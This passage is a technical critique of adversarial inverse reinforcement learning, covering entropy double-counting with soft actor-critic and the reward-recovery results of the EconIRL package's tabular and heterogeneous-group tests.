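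AIRL with soft actor-critic can create such a difference by counting entropy twice. The reward AIRL passes to the policy, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus with weight 1. Soft actor-critic adds its own bonus with weight α, which raises the total weight to 1 + α. Suppose a problem has a single state and the expert goes left 80% of the time. The optimal f is then log π_E. With α = 0.2, the learner's best policy has log-odds of (log 4)/1.2, so it goes left 76% of the time.

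In a larger problem, the policy would then also visit states at different rates from the expert, and that mismatch affects g. Passing f alone to soft actor-critic with α = 1 would avoid the double counting. PPO without its own entropy bonus also avoids it but still maximises f plus entropy, so the paper's contrast between a method with entropy and one without is misleading.

Differences in learning speed could also explain the results. PPO learns more slowly than soft actor-critic, so its discriminator trains on more kinds of imperfect behaviour before the policy resembles the expert. Gleave and colleagues suspected that AIRL's rewards fail on the transitions a new policy makes while it is still learning, and training against PPO would expose the discriminator to more of these transitions. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

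Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried an optimiser that learns a deterministic policy and has no entropy bonus. It had vanishing gradients during imitation, so removing entropy altogether is not a simple solution.

### A tabular test against a known reward

EconIRL, an open-source package for inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice, includes a more direct test. EconIRL's *AIRL* describes a synthetic environment with 16 states, 4 actions and a state-only reward that is linear in four known features. The estimator received 24,000 observations and the exact transition probabilities, and ran for 150 rounds. It computed each new policy by solving the soft Bellman equation, so a weak optimiser could not affect the result.

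| Quantity | Error |
|---|---|
| Policy (total variation distance) | 0.006 |
| Reward (normalised root-mean-square error) | 0.100 |
| Value function (normalised root-mean-square error) | 0.110 |
| Q-function (normalised root-mean-square error) | 0.120 |

The policy was almost exact, while the reward had an error of about 10% after EconIRL projected the learned and true rewards onto the feature space. As the two-state example showed, small errors in a policy can correspond to larger ones in the reward. The result supports AIRL's recovery claim in a favourable setting. The setting was favourable because four features leave far fewer unknowns than 16 separate state rewards would, and because the test used exact transition probabilities, which most users do not have.

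EconIRL repeats the recovery theorem's state-only, decomposability and exact-optimum conditions for g to be the true reward. For estimation, it also requires correct transition probabilities supplied from outside, non-redundant features, a finite state space and an environment that does not change over time.

The documentation states the recovery theorem for deterministic dynamics but does not specify whether the test's transitions were deterministic. If they were random, the test shows that AIRL can come close to the reward even when the theorem's assumption does not hold, which would agree with the small errors calculated earlier for a mildly random example.

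The test also measures the loss after three changes to the environment: 0.0029 after shifting the reward, 0.0038 after changing the transition probabilities and 0.0050 after removing an action. These are losses for the old AIRL policy, not for a new policy trained on g. They show that the old policy still worked, but they don't test whether the reward transfers, since an accurate copy of the expert with no reward would have done about as well.

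A second environment has an absorbing state, an exit action with a known payoff, and rewards that depend on the action. EconIRL's *Simulation Study* of AIRL reports that the state-only version failed every check there, and attributes this to a structural limit that tuning cannot remove. The package therefore includes a variant, AIRL-Het, that anchors the exit action and allows different groups of people to have different rewards.

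EconIRL's *Simulation Study* tests AIRL-Het on simulated readers of serialised books, who belong to two hidden groups and can read, wait or exit. It checks the rewards recovered for each group and the assignment of readers to groups. The loss after a change in the transition probabilities came close to EconIRL's limit for passing.
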